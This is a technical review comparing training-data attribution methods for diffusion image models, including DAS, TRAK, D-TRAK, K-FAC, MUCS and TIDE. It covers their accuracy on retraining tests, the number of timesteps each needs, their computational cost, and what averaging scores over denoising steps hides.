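The parameter estimate is exact when the model is linear. For example, fitting one number to four targets by least squares gives their average. Every gradient is 1, so $H_t=4$ and each leverage is 0.25. If the average is 0.2 above one target, the formula gives an increase of $0.2/(4\times0.75)\approx0.067$ in the fitted number when that target is removed. The average of the other three targets is higher by the same amount.

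Averaging $\tau_i(t)$ over the timesteps gives the full DAS score. If $\bar g$, $\bar g_i$ and $\bar r_i$ are the averaged gradients and errors, the version that needs less computation is

$$\tau_i=\left(\frac{\bar g^\top \bar H^{-1}\bar g_i\,\bar r_i}{1-\bar h_i}\right)^{2} .$$

Here $\bar H$ and $\bar h_i$ come from the averaged gradients.

A real network predicts thousands of values, and it isn't obvious how DAS reduces them to a single gradient. Lin, Tao and colleagues write the gradient of the noise prediction without saying how the values are combined. According to Park and colleagues, DAS uses the sum of the absolute values of the prediction. Liu and colleagues describe it in one place as summing the outputs and in another as using the denoising loss. The released code is probably the best starting point for reproducing the results.

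### How a squared score can predict the loss

The DAS score is a square, so it can't be negative, and a photograph that improved the model's fit to the picture could get the same score as one that worsened it. Lin, Tao and colleagues still use DAS to predict the diffusion loss in their LDS tests. In an appendix, they argue that the squared difference in predictions ranks retrained models in the same order as the change in loss.

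Write $a$ for the noise predicted by the original model and $b$ for the noise predicted by the retrained one. The rise in loss after retraining splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-b\|^2-\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-a\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|a-b\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon-a)\cdot(a-b)\big].$$

The first part is the squared difference that DAS estimates, and the second is, to first order, the change in loss that TRAK and influence functions estimate.

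Lin, Tao and colleagues use a similar expansion that contains the retrained model's error $\epsilon-b$. They argue that the product term is zero because the error of the best possible predictor is uncorrelated with any function of its input. But this holds on average over all the data, and need not hold for one picture. If it held for each picture, the gradient of the loss on each picture would be zero, because that gradient is also an average of errors multiplied by a function of the input. Dropping the product term from their version also has the odd consequence that training on half the data can never increase the loss on the picture.

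Keeping both terms gives a more plausible explanation of why DAS predicts the loss well. For one photograph among thousands, $a-b$ is tiny and its square is far smaller, so the product term should dominate. But the LDS test removes half of the training set, so the squared term could be large.

The squared effects of removing images separately don't necessarily add up to the squared effect of removing them together. If removing one photograph raises a prediction by 1 and removing another lowers it by 1, removing both may leave the prediction unchanged, but their squared effects add up to 2. With thousands of photographs whose effects point in unrelated directions, these discrepancies should partly average out. An artist still can't tell from the score whether a photograph helped or hurt.

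### Changes in the picture

Lin, Tao and colleagues also tested whether noise predictions follow changes in the picture better than the loss does. They generated 60 pictures with a model trained on CIFAR-2. For each picture, they retrained a separate model without 1,000 random training images and generated again from the same seed. They measured the pixel distance between the two pictures in each pair. They also ran both models from the same noisy starting point and averaged the differences in loss and in predicted noise over the whole denoising process.

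Pixel distance correlated more strongly with the difference in noise predictions (0.485) than with the difference in loss (0.257). The two pairs with the smallest difference in loss, 0.0007, were among the five pairs whose pictures differed most. Lin, Tao and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. After retraining without the cats, the same seed would probably produce a dog, but the loss might be just as low.

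The result supports their argument, but the evidence is limited. With 60 pairs, the usual 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are about 0 to 0.48 for the loss and about 0.26 to 0.66 for the noise predictions. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in pixel distance. The comparison may also favour the noise predictions, because the difference between them is unsigned, like a pixel distance, whereas a change in loss can be positive or negative.

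The test also tracks the models' predictions during denoising, which directly determine the finished image. DAS compares predictions on re-noised copies of that image, so the correlation could be lower for the quantity DAS estimates.

### A better matrix for the ordinary loss

Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the ordinary diffusion loss and changed the matrix in the influence function instead. TRAK replaces the Hessian with a matrix made from products of loss gradients. This matrix equals the Hessian only if the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the parameters, which is a demanding condition. The Gauss–Newton matrix requires only that the network's predictions be linear in the parameters:

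$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[2\,J^\top J\big].$$

The true noise doesn't appear in the matrix $G$, so switching from the loss to D-TRAK's squared size would leave $G$ unchanged. In TRAK, the same switch changes both the matrix and the gradients, which makes it harder to tell why D-TRAK works.

Computing $J$ directly would take a backward pass for each of its 3,072 rows. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead add standard normal noise to the network's own prediction and treat the result as the target. The gradient of the squared error is then a random combination of the rows of $J$. Taking the outer product of this gradient with itself and averaging over many draws of the noise gives $G$, up to a constant.

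The full matrix is still far too large to store. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between layers, so it can handle each layer separately. Like TID, it works with the two factors of a linear layer's gradient, the inputs and the output gradients. It averages the products of the inputs with each other in one matrix and the products of the output gradients with each other in another, then combines the two. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its part of $G$ has about 69 billion entries. The two smaller matrices have 262,144 entries each, and inverting them separately is enough to invert the combination.

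With the loss as output function, this method had a higher LDS than both TRAK and D-TRAK in all the tests Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran. So the loss gradient can work well, and at least part of its poor performance in TRAK seems to come from other parts of TRAK. But the choice between the two theoretical matrices mattered fairly little. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues applied K-FAC to TRAK's matrix instead of the Gauss–Newton matrix, the results were only slightly worse.

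The order of averaging may matter more. TRAK averages each image's gradients over timesteps before multiplying them, whereas the best K-FAC versions multiply first and then average, for both matrices. A version that averaged first had the lowest LDS of the variants tested, although it also differed in how it combined positions within an image.

K-FAC was also less sensitive to the damping term $\lambda$. Any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well, whereas TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when $\lambda$ was too small. Tuning $\lambda$ by LDS requires retraining many models, which attribution methods are supposed to avoid.

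### Standing in for the probability of a picture

Mlodozeniec and colleagues considered three substitutes for the log-probability of generating a picture:

- the diffusion loss
- the variational bound
- the probability of the particular sampling trajectory that led to the picture

The last option requires the saved trajectory. It also depends on the random noise that the sampler added, because its gradient weights the network's outputs by that noise.

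They could also compute an exact log-probability with a deterministic version of the model, after adding small random amounts to the pixel values to make the data distribution continuous. Its gradients are difficult to compute, so they used it mainly to check the substitutes. This method also applies only when the sampler is deterministic.

The gradient of the loss predicted changes in both the bound and the exact log-probability better than the gradient of the bound did, although one would expect the bound's own gradient to predict its changes best. Zheng and colleagues had found the same for the bound, but they changed the weights on both the query and the training side. Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed only the query gradient and left the training gradients and the matrix as the theory requires, so a mismatch on the training side can't be the whole explanation.

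To find out why the bound's gradient does badly, they predicted the loss at one timestep with the gradient of the loss at another. On CIFAR-2, gradients from larger timesteps generally predicted changes at smaller timesteps well, sometimes better than gradients from the correct timestep. Losses at timesteps between about 200 and 500 were good predictors for many other timesteps. The bound puts much of its weight on the smallest timesteps, where the estimates are least reliable, which may be why its gradient does badly.

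This pattern depends on how much the data changes. The straight-line approximation should be more accurate for smaller changes, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeated the test after halving the weight of the selected training images instead of removing them. Correlations between different timesteps then often became negative. Even with the correct timestep, influence functions completely failed to predict loss changes at timestep 200 or below. It is therefore risky to assume that timesteps 200 to 500 are always a good choice.

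Influence functions also often got the direction of the change wrong. They predicted that removing a random half of the training set would lower the loss on a generated image about as often as it would raise it. The loss actually rose nearly always, and at timesteps 1, 50 and 100 on CIFAR-2 it rose every time. The predicted changes tended to be too large.

The predictions split evenly because, at an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training images add up to zero, and so do their influence scores. If removing one half of the images is predicted to raise the loss, removing the other half must be predicted to lower it by the same amount. But a model trained on either half has less data, so both models may fit the picture worse. The squared difference that DAS estimates is always positive, so it could account for part of this rise. If removing data nearly always raises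 the loss, DAS may lose little in this test by ignoring the sign.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models on different subsets of CIFAR-10. Beyond a certain subset size, the log-probability, the bound and the loss of a given picture were nearly the same for every model. An artist's photographs may therefore have almost no measurable effect on the probability of a picture if the model has plenty of other training data.

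### Results at 100 timesteps

The LDS results below are for generated images with 100 attribution timesteps. The results for TRAK and D-TRAK on CIFAR-2 are higher than in the earlier table because the gradients here have 32,768 numbers instead of 4,096.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey TRAK, averaged | 12.21 | 7.26 | 10.87 | 11.41 | 13.31 |
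| TRAK | 15.87 | 10.33 | 14.71 | 20.02 | 19.54 |
| D-TRAK | 25.67 | 16.11 | 21.47 | 26.53 | 23.85 |
| DAS | 30.68 | 23.69 | 30.68 | 32.31 | 32.77 |

The methods rank in the same order on all five datasets, and the reported uncertainties are about one point or less. On CIFAR-2, D-TRAK scored almost 10 points higher than TRAK, and DAS scored another 5 points higher. But DAS's LDS of 30.68 is a rank correlation of only about 0.31, so even DAS leaves most of the differences between retrained models unexplained.

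The K-FAC results don't belong in this table because they come from a different setup. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 250 random draws of timestep and noise for each gradient on CIFAR, generated images with 1,000 inference steps instead of 50, and tuned the damping separately. They reran TRAK and D-TRAK in the same setup, so their comparison of K-FAC with those methods is fair. They didn't test DAS, so the two sets of results don't show whether DAS or K-FAC is better.

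DAS and D-TRAK differ in more than the quantity they differentiate, since DAS also uses the errors, the leverage and the square. Liu and colleagues changed only this quantity within their method TID and repeated the removal test on CIFAR-10. TID's average score was 0.835 with the sum of the network's outputs, 0.814 with their squared size and 0.757 with the denoising loss. The first two scores are within one standard error of each other, but the loss seems to be worse. Their network predicts the clean image instead of the noise, which suggests that the advantage over the loss isn't limited to networks that predict noise.

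The errors and leverage made almost no difference in TID. Adding the errors gave a score of 0.832, and adding leverage as well gave 0.838. DAS's performance may therefore come more from its choice of output than from these corrections, though nobody seems to have tested this within DAS. Liu and colleagues also found that the Gauss–Newton matrix lowered their score to 0.792, whereas it slightly improved the results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. The best matrix probably depends on the rest of the method.

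A loss can still be useful when a method measures its change directly instead of estimating it from a gradient. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) describes MUCS, which fine-tunes the model to unlearn the generated picture and then averages the resulting changes in loss on each training image, using the same noise before and after fine-tuning. In the removal tests of Liu and colleagues, MUCS scored 0.870 on CIFAR-10, ahead of TID's 0.835. TID scored higher on ArtBench-10 (0.889 to 0.850) and MS COCO (0.783 to 0.738).

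## How many steps are needed and what they cost

Most of the results so far come from averages over 100 attribution timesteps. The training loss covers 1,000, and using all of them improves the scores. But each extra timestep requires another gradient for every training image, and for 50,000 photographs this can take more computation than training the model.

### Counting the gradients

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The number of gradients a method needs for the training set is

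$$\text{images}\times\text{attribution timesteps}\times\text{noise draws}\times\text{checkpoints}.$$

Computing gradients for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at 100 timesteps, with one noise draw per timestep and only the final checkpoint, takes 50,000 × 100, or 5 million, gradient computations. A TracIn score over four checkpoints would take 20 million.

Training the CIFAR-10 model of Zheng and colleagues took 10 million gradients, one for each photograph in each of 200 epochs. Attribution takes half as many gradients with 100 timesteps and five times as many with all 1,000.

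Liu and colleagues timed DAS using 100 timesteps on a CIFAR-10 model with about 100 million parameters. Processing the training set took 18.1 hours on one H100 GPU, or 13.0 milliseconds per image per timestep. At that speed, 10 timesteps would take 1.8 hours and 1,000 would take seven and a half days. The larger images in MS COCO took 23.2 milliseconds per image per timestep.

Much of this time probably goes into shortening the gradients. This version of DAS projects the gradient at every timestep, so 5 million times it multiplies a gradient of 100 million numbers by a matrix with 16,384 columns. Liu and colleagues computed just as many gradients, but without projecting them, to estimate the matrices for their own method, TID, at 100 noise levels, which took 5.0 hours. DAS also needs extra forward passes for the prediction errors, but those alone are unlikely to explain the difference in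 time. Zheng and colleagues average the full gradients first, so they need only one projection per image.

Storage doesn't grow with the number of timesteps if the method keeps only the average gradient for each image. At 32,768 numbers per image and 4 bytes per number, the averages for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images take up about 6.6 GB. Keeping the gradients for 100 timesteps separately would take 655 GB.

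The method does all of this work once. For each new picture, it computes only that picture's gradients and compares their average with the stored vectors. With 100 re-noised copies and one model, it computes 100 gradients, which takes 1.3 seconds at the speed above. The comparison takes about 1.6 billion multiplications, which is very little for a GPU.

Following the sampling trajectory with the full method of Georgiev and colleagues takes much more work. For 50 inference steps, 20 noise draws at each step and 100 separately trained models, the networks have to process

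$$50\times20\times100=100{,}000$$

noisy images forwards and backwards. This is a thousand times as many as before and would take about 22 minutes at 13 milliseconds each. Because the method adds up the 20 squared errors before taking the gradient, it has only 5,000 gradients to project, so the real time could be shorter. Training the 100 models takes far longer than any of this.

### Accuracy with 10, 100 and 1,000 timesteps

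Zheng and colleagues tested TRAK and D-TRAK on CIFAR-2 with three different numbers of evenly spaced timesteps, and Lin, Tao and colleagues did the same for DAS. All the tests used one noise draw per timestep and reduced the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The table gives the LDS for each test.

| Method and target | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, generated images | 5.14 | 12.05 | 15.46 |
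| D-TRAK, generated images | 16.20 | 22.62 | 23.94 |
| DAS, generated images | 20.01 | 29.58 | 30.58 |
| TRAK, held-out photographs | 10.66 | 19.50 | 22.42 |
| D-TRAK, held-out photographs | 24.78 | 30.81 | 32.37 |
| DAS, held-out photographs | 33.04 | 42.02 | 43.13 |

Lin, Tao and colleagues conclude that 10 or 100 timesteps perform comparably to 1,000. This holds reasonably well for DAS at 100 timesteps, where it keeps 97% of its full score on generated images. With 10 timesteps, DAS loses about a third of its score. TRAK needs more timesteps than the other two methods, and its score still rises by over 3 points between 100 and 1,000.

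The loss from using only 10 timesteps also depends on the dataset. These are the results for generated images with 10 and then 100 timesteps, this time with 32,768 numbers per gradient.

| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.20 → 10.33 | 11.05 → 16.11 | 15.24 → 23.69 |
| CelebA | 7.02 → 14.71 | 16.84 → 21.47 | 28.73 → 30.68 |
| ArtBench-2 | 7.78 → 20.02 | 24.16 → 26.53 | 30.81 → 32.31 |
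| ArtBench-5 | 8.79 → 19.54 | 21.56 → 23.85 | 31.74 → 32.77 |

For DAS, 10 timesteps are nearly enough on the two ArtBench datasets and on CelebA, but not on CIFAR-10, so 10 may not be enough on a new dataset. More timesteps don't help every method. TracIn's LDS on generated CIFAR-2 images was 3.76 with 10 timesteps and 3.70 with 100.

### Sampling error

One reason for the gains is that the gradient varies with the noise draw, so a single draw gives a noisy estimate of the average gradient. Averaging over more draws makes the estimate more accurate.

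A rough formula shows how far this explanation goes. Suppose each attribution score is the value it would have with unlimited sampling plus a random error, and that the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of timesteps $T$. Let $c$ be the number of timesteps at which the errors vary as much as the true scores do. Then

$$\text{LDS}(T)\approx\frac{\text{LDS}(\infty)}{\sqrt{1+c/T}} .$$

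The formula has two unknowns, so the results for 10 and 100 timesteps determine them, and the result for 1,000 serves as a check. For generated CIFAR-2 images, this gives the following values.

| Method | $c$ | Limit with unlimited timesteps | Prediction for 1,000 | Actual LDS at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 100 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 15.46 |
| D-TRAK | 12 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 23.94 |
| DAS | 15 | 31.7 | 31.5 | 30.58 |

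All three predictions are within a point of the actual result. The formula is a simplification. For example, it treats the errors as independent, but an error in the generated picture's gradient affects the scores of all the training images together. Still, it suggests that TRAK's gradients are much noisier than D-TRAK's, which is consistent with random noise entering the gradient of the diffusion loss twice.

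One method can score higher with 10 timesteps than another does with 100. D-TRAK scored 16.20 with 10 timesteps, while TRAK scored 12.05 with 100 and 15.46 with 1,000. TRAK starts with more sampling error, and even without that error its estimated limit is only 17. More timesteps make an estimate more precise, but they can't make up for estimating a quantity that predicts the results of retraining less well. Similarly, DAS with 10 timesteps scored higher on generated images than D-TRAK with 100 on CelebA and both ArtBench datasets, but not on CIFAR-2 or CIFAR-10.

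### Covering the noise levels

Extra noise draws at the same timestep reduce sampling error but give no information about other noise levels. With 10 evenly spaced timesteps, only two, 501 and 601, fall in the interval where the CIFAR-10 horse forms. If a photograph mattered mainly at timestep 550, the average would include its effect only to the extent that the gradients at 501 and 601 resemble the one at 550.

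For a fixed number of gradients, the spread of the timesteps can matter a lot. TRAK scored about 7 points lower with 100 timesteps between 1 and 100 than with 100 spread over the whole range. Spacing the timesteps evenly also avoids the gaps that random sampling can leave. Ten timesteps drawn at random have about an 11% chance of missing any given fifth of the range.

Coverage probably matters less beyond 100 timesteps. With 100 evenly spaced timesteps, the gap between neighbours is 10, and near the middle of the range $\bar\alpha_t$ changes by only about 10% over that gap. The gain from 100 to 1,000 therefore probably comes mostly from lower sampling error. From 10 to 100, both explanations apply, and the tests above can't separate them because they use one noise draw per timestep. Comparing 10 draws at each of 10 timesteps with one draw at each of 100 would separate them with the same amount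 of compute.

Using more timesteps for the generated picture than for each training image adds little computation. All 1,000 timesteps for one picture take 1,000 gradients, compared with the 5 million for the training set. Xie and colleagues use 50 timesteps for the picture and one for each training image at every checkpoint.

The results for averaged Journey TRAK are mixed evidence that a better query gradient may help. That method always uses 50 inference steps for the generated image, so the number of attribution timesteps presumably applies only to the training images. With 10 attribution timesteps, it beat TRAK on CIFAR-2 by 7.73 to 5.78 and on CIFAR-10 by 3.71 to 2.20, but with 100 it lost on both. This would be expected if 10 timesteps were too few for TRAK's query gradient. However, TRAK was ahead on CelebA and both ArtBench datasets even with 10 timesteps.

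### Using fewer images or parameters

Skipping training images that are unlikely to matter also saves computation. Lin, Tao and colleagues used CLIP to pick the 1,000 CIFAR-2 photographs most similar to each target, computed DAS scores for those, and gave the other 4,000 a score of zero. This lowered the LDS on generated images from 29.60 to 23.31 with 100 timesteps, and from 21.24 to 17.73 with 10.

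For a single picture, this cuts the number of training gradients to a fifth. The saving shrinks with more pictures because each has its own candidates. If the candidate sets were unrelated, 10 pictures would need gradients for about 89% of the training set. DAS also builds its matrix from the training gradients, so it would have to estimate that matrix from a sample.

Limiting the calculation to part of the network lowered the LDS less. The CIFAR models are U-Nets, which shrink the image to a coarse representation and then build it back to full size. Using only the parameters in the second half gave an LDS of 27.54 with 100 timesteps, compared with 29.60 for the whole network. These layers are closest to the output, so the backward pass can stop early, and the shorter gradient takes less computation to project.

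The Stable Diffusion experiments needed gradients for only 25.5 million parameters because Lin, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. The scores therefore cover only the paintings used for fine-tuning, not the much larger collection used to train the original model.

When storage is plentiful, keeping longer gradients may be more worthwhile than adding timesteps. For TRAK on generated CIFAR-2 images with 100 timesteps, going from 4,096 to 32,768 numbers per gradient raised the LDS from 12.05 to 15.87, slightly more than the gain from using 1,000 timesteps with the shorter gradients. For the 5,000 photographs, the longer gradients take up about 655 MB instead of 82 MB.

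### One timestep for video

Each gradient takes more compute in a video model, and *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) uses only one timestep. Its method, Motive, searches for the training clips that most influenced the motion in a generated video. It weights the loss by how much each part of the frame moves, then compares gradients reduced to 512 numbers and scaled to unit length. For 10,000 clips it needs 10,000 gradients, while averaging over 10 timesteps would need 100,000.

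The single timestep is 751 out of 1,000, which the paper describes as the midpoint of generation. At higher timesteps, noise hides most of the motion. At lower ones, the video has nearly formed and the gradients reflect fine detail.

Motive also uses the same noise draw for every clip, which makes comparisons between clips more reliable. Suppose the model's loss is 0.020 on clip A and 0.022 on clip B with an easy draw, and 0.040 and 0.042 with a hard one. If A gets the hard draw and B the easy one, A appears to have the higher loss. Using either draw for both clips correctly shows that A's loss is lower.

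The scores at timestep 751 had a rank correlation of 0.66 with an average over 10 timesteps. Two rankings with that correlation can still differ a lot, and the 10-timestep average is itself only an estimate. Wu and colleagues nevertheless consider the match close enough and say that averaging more timesteps adds little.

To test whether the selected clips are useful for training, they also fine-tuned a video model with 1.3 billion parameters on the top 10% of clips and measured its "dynamic degree", a benchmark score for how much motion the generated videos contain. The model scored 47.6%, compared with 41.3% for a random 10% and 42.0% for all the clips. Without the motion weighting, the same single-timestep method scored 43.8%, so the weighting accounted for more than half of the gain over random selection. One timestep therefore seems to be enough to find useful clips, which is an easier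 task than predicting the effect of removing each one.

### Unlearning the generated picture

In May 2026, *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* introduced MUCS, an unlearning method that avoids computing a gradient for each training image.

First, MUCS fine-tunes a copy of the model. Each update lowers the loss on a batch of training images, to preserve what the model has learned, while raising the loss on the generated picture. Fine-tuning stops when the loss on the picture reaches 95% of an untrained network's loss. On MS COCO, this took 109 updates on average.

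MUCS then runs both models on every training image at 100 noise levels. With $\ell_{ij}$ for the original model's loss on image $i$ at noise level $j$ and $\ell'_{ij}$ for the loss after unlearning, the score is essentially

$$\tau_i=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\frac{\ell'_{ij}-\ell_{ij}}{\ell'_{ij}+\ell_{ij}} .$$

Dividing by the sum keeps noise levels with large losses from dominating the average, because a rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2. On MS COCO, using plain differences instead lowered the average score in the removal test by 5.7%.

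MUCS takes its noise levels from the sampler's schedule but leaves out the last 30% of steps because they mostly add fine detail. Including them lowered the score by only 1.6%, while drawing noise levels from the training distribution lowered it by 5.3%. Using the same 100 noise draws for both models and every training image mattered much more. Without shared draws, the score fell by 19%, from 0.757 to about 0.61. Random deletion scores 0.5, so the method lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

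On the same kind of test, MUCS scored 0.897 on CIFAR-10, 0.843 on ArtBench-10 and 0.757 on MS COCO, compared with 0.786, 0.762 and 0.715 for DAS. MUCS was also faster, taking 22.8 minutes on an H100 for one CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 66.7 minutes for DAS and 57.4 for D-TRAK.

These times seem inconsistent with the 1.3 seconds calculated earlier for a new picture, probably because the experiments had 20 pictures per run and the times for DAS and D-TRAK include a share of the work on the training set. Dividing the 18.1 hours that Liu and colleagues measured by 20 gives 54 minutes. With 1,000 pictures, the share would be about one minute each, but MUCS would still need 22.8 minutes per picture because it starts again for each one. At these speeds, DAS becomes faster than MUCS after roughly 50 pictures.

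MUCS could save some of that time by using the same noise draws for all pictures. The original model's losses on the training images would then never change, and storing all 5 million of them would take only 20 MB.

### From TID to TIDE

TID (September 2026) computes gradients for every training image but doesn't average them. It uses 32 noise levels, the same number as the sampler's steps, with one noise draw per level, shared by all images. At each level, it compares the generated image's gradient with the training image's gradient and squares the result. The score is the unweighted average of the 32 squares.

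When Liu and colleagues gave each image its own noise draws instead, the average score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.758, a smaller drop than for MUCS.

TID has to square before it averages, so it can't store one average gradient per training image. Storing what it needs for each noise level would take about a petabyte for CIFAR-10. TID therefore recomputes the training gradients whenever someone has new pictures to attribute. That takes 50,000 × 32, or 1.6 million, gradients, whether there is one picture or a whole batch to share them. Estimating TID's matrices takes the same number of gradients and took 1.7 hours, so a batch of 20 pictures probably takes at least 5 minutes per picture.

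To avoid this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network, TIDE, to imitate TID's rankings. TIDE converts the diffusion model's internal activations from one forward pass into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Two images should have similar embeddings if TID gives the pair a high score.

Training TIDE doesn't change the diffusion model. Each training step uses 128 training images with the same noise level and noise draw. Computing 128 gradients gives TID scores for more than 16,000 ordered pairs of images, and TIDE learns to put the pairs in the same order as those scores, with most weight on the top of each ranking.

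To attribute a new picture, TIDE computes its embeddings at 32 noise levels, compares each one with the training images' embeddings at the same level, and averages the 32 similarities. This takes milliseconds, less time than generating the picture. TIDE's rankings of the training images correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89, even though TIDE was trained without any generated pictures.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with times for one H100. The last two columns give the average score in the removal tests of Liu and colleagues. Their results for MUCS and DAS differ somewhat from the earlier results.

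| Method | One-time work | Work for each new picture | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 98 seconds | One pass through CLIP | 0.613 | 0.704 |
| DAS | 18.1 hours | 100 gradients | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | None | Fine-tuning and 10 million forward passes | 0.870 | 0.738 |
| TID | 1.7 hours | A share of 1.6 million gradients | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 3.8 hours | 32 forward passes | 0.858 | 0.748 |

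TIDE has the best combination of speed and accuracy here. It scored slightly higher than TID on CIFAR-10, though within the uncertainty, and lower on MS COCO. On ArtBench-10, TIDE scored 0.850 and TID 0.889. Storing one embedding per training image takes 0.15 GB, but storing all 32 noise levels separately would take about 4.9 GB.

Liu and colleagues also ran TIDE with 1 and with 100 noise levels. The results varied less between these settings than between random seeds, so a single noise level worked about as well as 100. This is probably because TIDE learned from many noise levels and draws during training, where random errors in TID's scores would tend to cancel. The averaging happens once, during training, instead of again for every picture. A different diffusion model or dataset would need its own TIDE network.

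### Scoring without the network

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, from October 2025, needs no gradients or forward passes at all. It builds on a formula for the ideal denoiser. If a network fitted its training set perfectly, its estimate of the clean image would be a weighted average of the training images, in which image $x_i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

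At high noise levels, all the training images have similar weights, and at low noise levels the closest match gets almost all of the weight. The noise level is a number in the formula for these weights, so computing them at more levels doesn't require running a network.

A model that followed the formula exactly for whole images would only reproduce its training set. The method therefore compares small patches at several scales, using convolutions for speed. Its accuracy is close to that of gradient-based methods. But it doesn't use the trained network, so it would give a picture the same scores whichever model had generated it, even if one of the models had been trained without some of the photographs.

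## What an average over steps leaves out

Averaging over more timesteps makes the score more precise, but the average can still hide differences between the scores at individual steps. Georgiev and colleagues raised this objection in an appendix to argue for scoring each step separately.

Their example is a generated picture of a red car on a grey background. A training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest attribution score early in sampling and the lowest later. They suggest that the photograph helped form the car's shape and then worked against the picture, possibly because its background was different. With a single score for the whole generation, they write, it is "unclear what the attribution score would signify" for this photograph.

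### How often the sign changes

Georgiev and colleagues chose the red car because it shows a reversal, so they also measured how common reversals are. For a given $K$, they calculated the share of generated images for which at least one training image had one of the $K$ highest scores at one step and one of the $K$ lowest at another. This share was about what random scores would produce, so a top score at one step doesn't make a bottom score at another any less likely.

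Random scores can easily produce a reversal because there are so many pairs of steps. With 50 inference steps and 50,000 photographs, if scores were random and independent, at least one photograph would have the highest score at one step and the lowest at another in about 5% of generated pictures. In about 99% of pictures, at least one would be among the ten highest at one step and the ten lowest at another. A single example like the red car could therefore be a coincidence.

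Some reversals may also come from training gradients with large norms, which tend to produce large positive or negative scores. The method uses the same training gradients at every step, so a photograph whose gradient has a large norm could rank near the top at one step and near the bottom at another without affecting the generated image in two distinct ways.

The other measurement covers all the scores, not only the extreme ones. Georgiev and colleagues computed the rank correlation between scores at different steps for 100 generated images. Scores were similar at nearby steps but nearly uncorrelated at steps 500 or more timesteps apart, on both CIFAR-10 and MS COCO.

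### What a score near zero can mean

In this invented example, three photographs have scores at four timesteps.

| Photograph | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 | Average | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car on grass | 4 | 3 | −3 | −4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey van | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The red car and the ship both have an average score of zero, but the ship had no effect at any step, while the red car had the largest effects in the table. If the red car's early scores reflect the shape of the car and its late scores reflect the background, a model trained without it might generate a different car on a different background. Both changes would appear in the picture even though the scores cancel in the average.

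Ignoring the signs of the scores prevents positive and negative steps from cancelling. The full form of DAS and the more recent TID similarly square each step's result before averaging. But squares and absolute values also make noise look like influence. If the ship's true scores are zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the average size of its estimated scores will be about 0.8, close to that of the van. Using more timesteps shrinks the signed average of the errors towards zero, but not their average size.

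### How much of the disagreement is noise

Random errors in the scores would also lower the correlation between steps. To see where such errors could come from, take a single model and leave out the damping term. The scores of all the training images at timestep $t$ form the vector $\Phi K\phi_t$, with $K=(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$. Multiplying the vectors for timesteps $s$ and $t$ gives

$$(\Phi K\phi_s)^\top(\Phi K\phi_t)=\phi_s^\top K\,\Phi^\top\Phi\,K\phi_t=\phi_s^\top K\phi_t .$$

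The correlation between two steps therefore depends mainly on whether the generated picture's two gradients point the same way after $K$ rescales them. Errors in the training gradients matter less than errors in $\phi_s$ and $\phi_t$, because both steps use the same training gradients. $\phi_s$ and $\phi_t$ each come from 20 noise draws per model. Averaging over 100 models should remove much of their error, but it is hard to say how much remains without measuring it.

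If a share $r$ of the variation in the scores at each step is real and the rest is independent error, the measured correlation between two steps is $r$ times the true one. With $r=0.2$, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.1, which might be described as "nearly uncorrelated". Even two steps with identical true scores would show a correlation of only 0.2.

If the scores are equally reliable at every timestep, errors of this kind lower the correlation by the same factor at every distance, so they can't explain why it falls as the steps move apart. They could contribute to the fall if the scores are less reliable at some timesteps. Two steps more than 500 timesteps apart always include one from the noisier half of the range and one from the cleaner half, so unreliable scores at either end would affect distant pairs most.

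Splitting the 100 models into two groups of 50 would show how much of the disagreement between steps is noise. The correlation between the two groups' scores at the same step estimates $r$. If it is 0.5, and scores for distant steps correlate at 0.05 across the groups, the true correlation between those steps is about 0.1. If it is only 0.1, the same correlation of 0.05 implies a true correlation of 0.5, and most of the apparent disagreement would be noise.

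Training is random, so even a score without estimation error may reflect an accident of one training run. Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, studied a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction the noisy image should move. They divided 28,000 celebrity faces into 12 groups and trained models that each left out one group. Models trained with different random seeds agreed on the most influential group for a picture only 25% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. Averaging over many models helps with this, but averaging over timesteps does not.

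My reading would be that noise accounts for part of the low correlation but not for all of it.

### What an exact score would need

Even noiseless scores at every step would not measure a training image's effect on the finished picture, because that effect depends on how the remaining steps transform each change.

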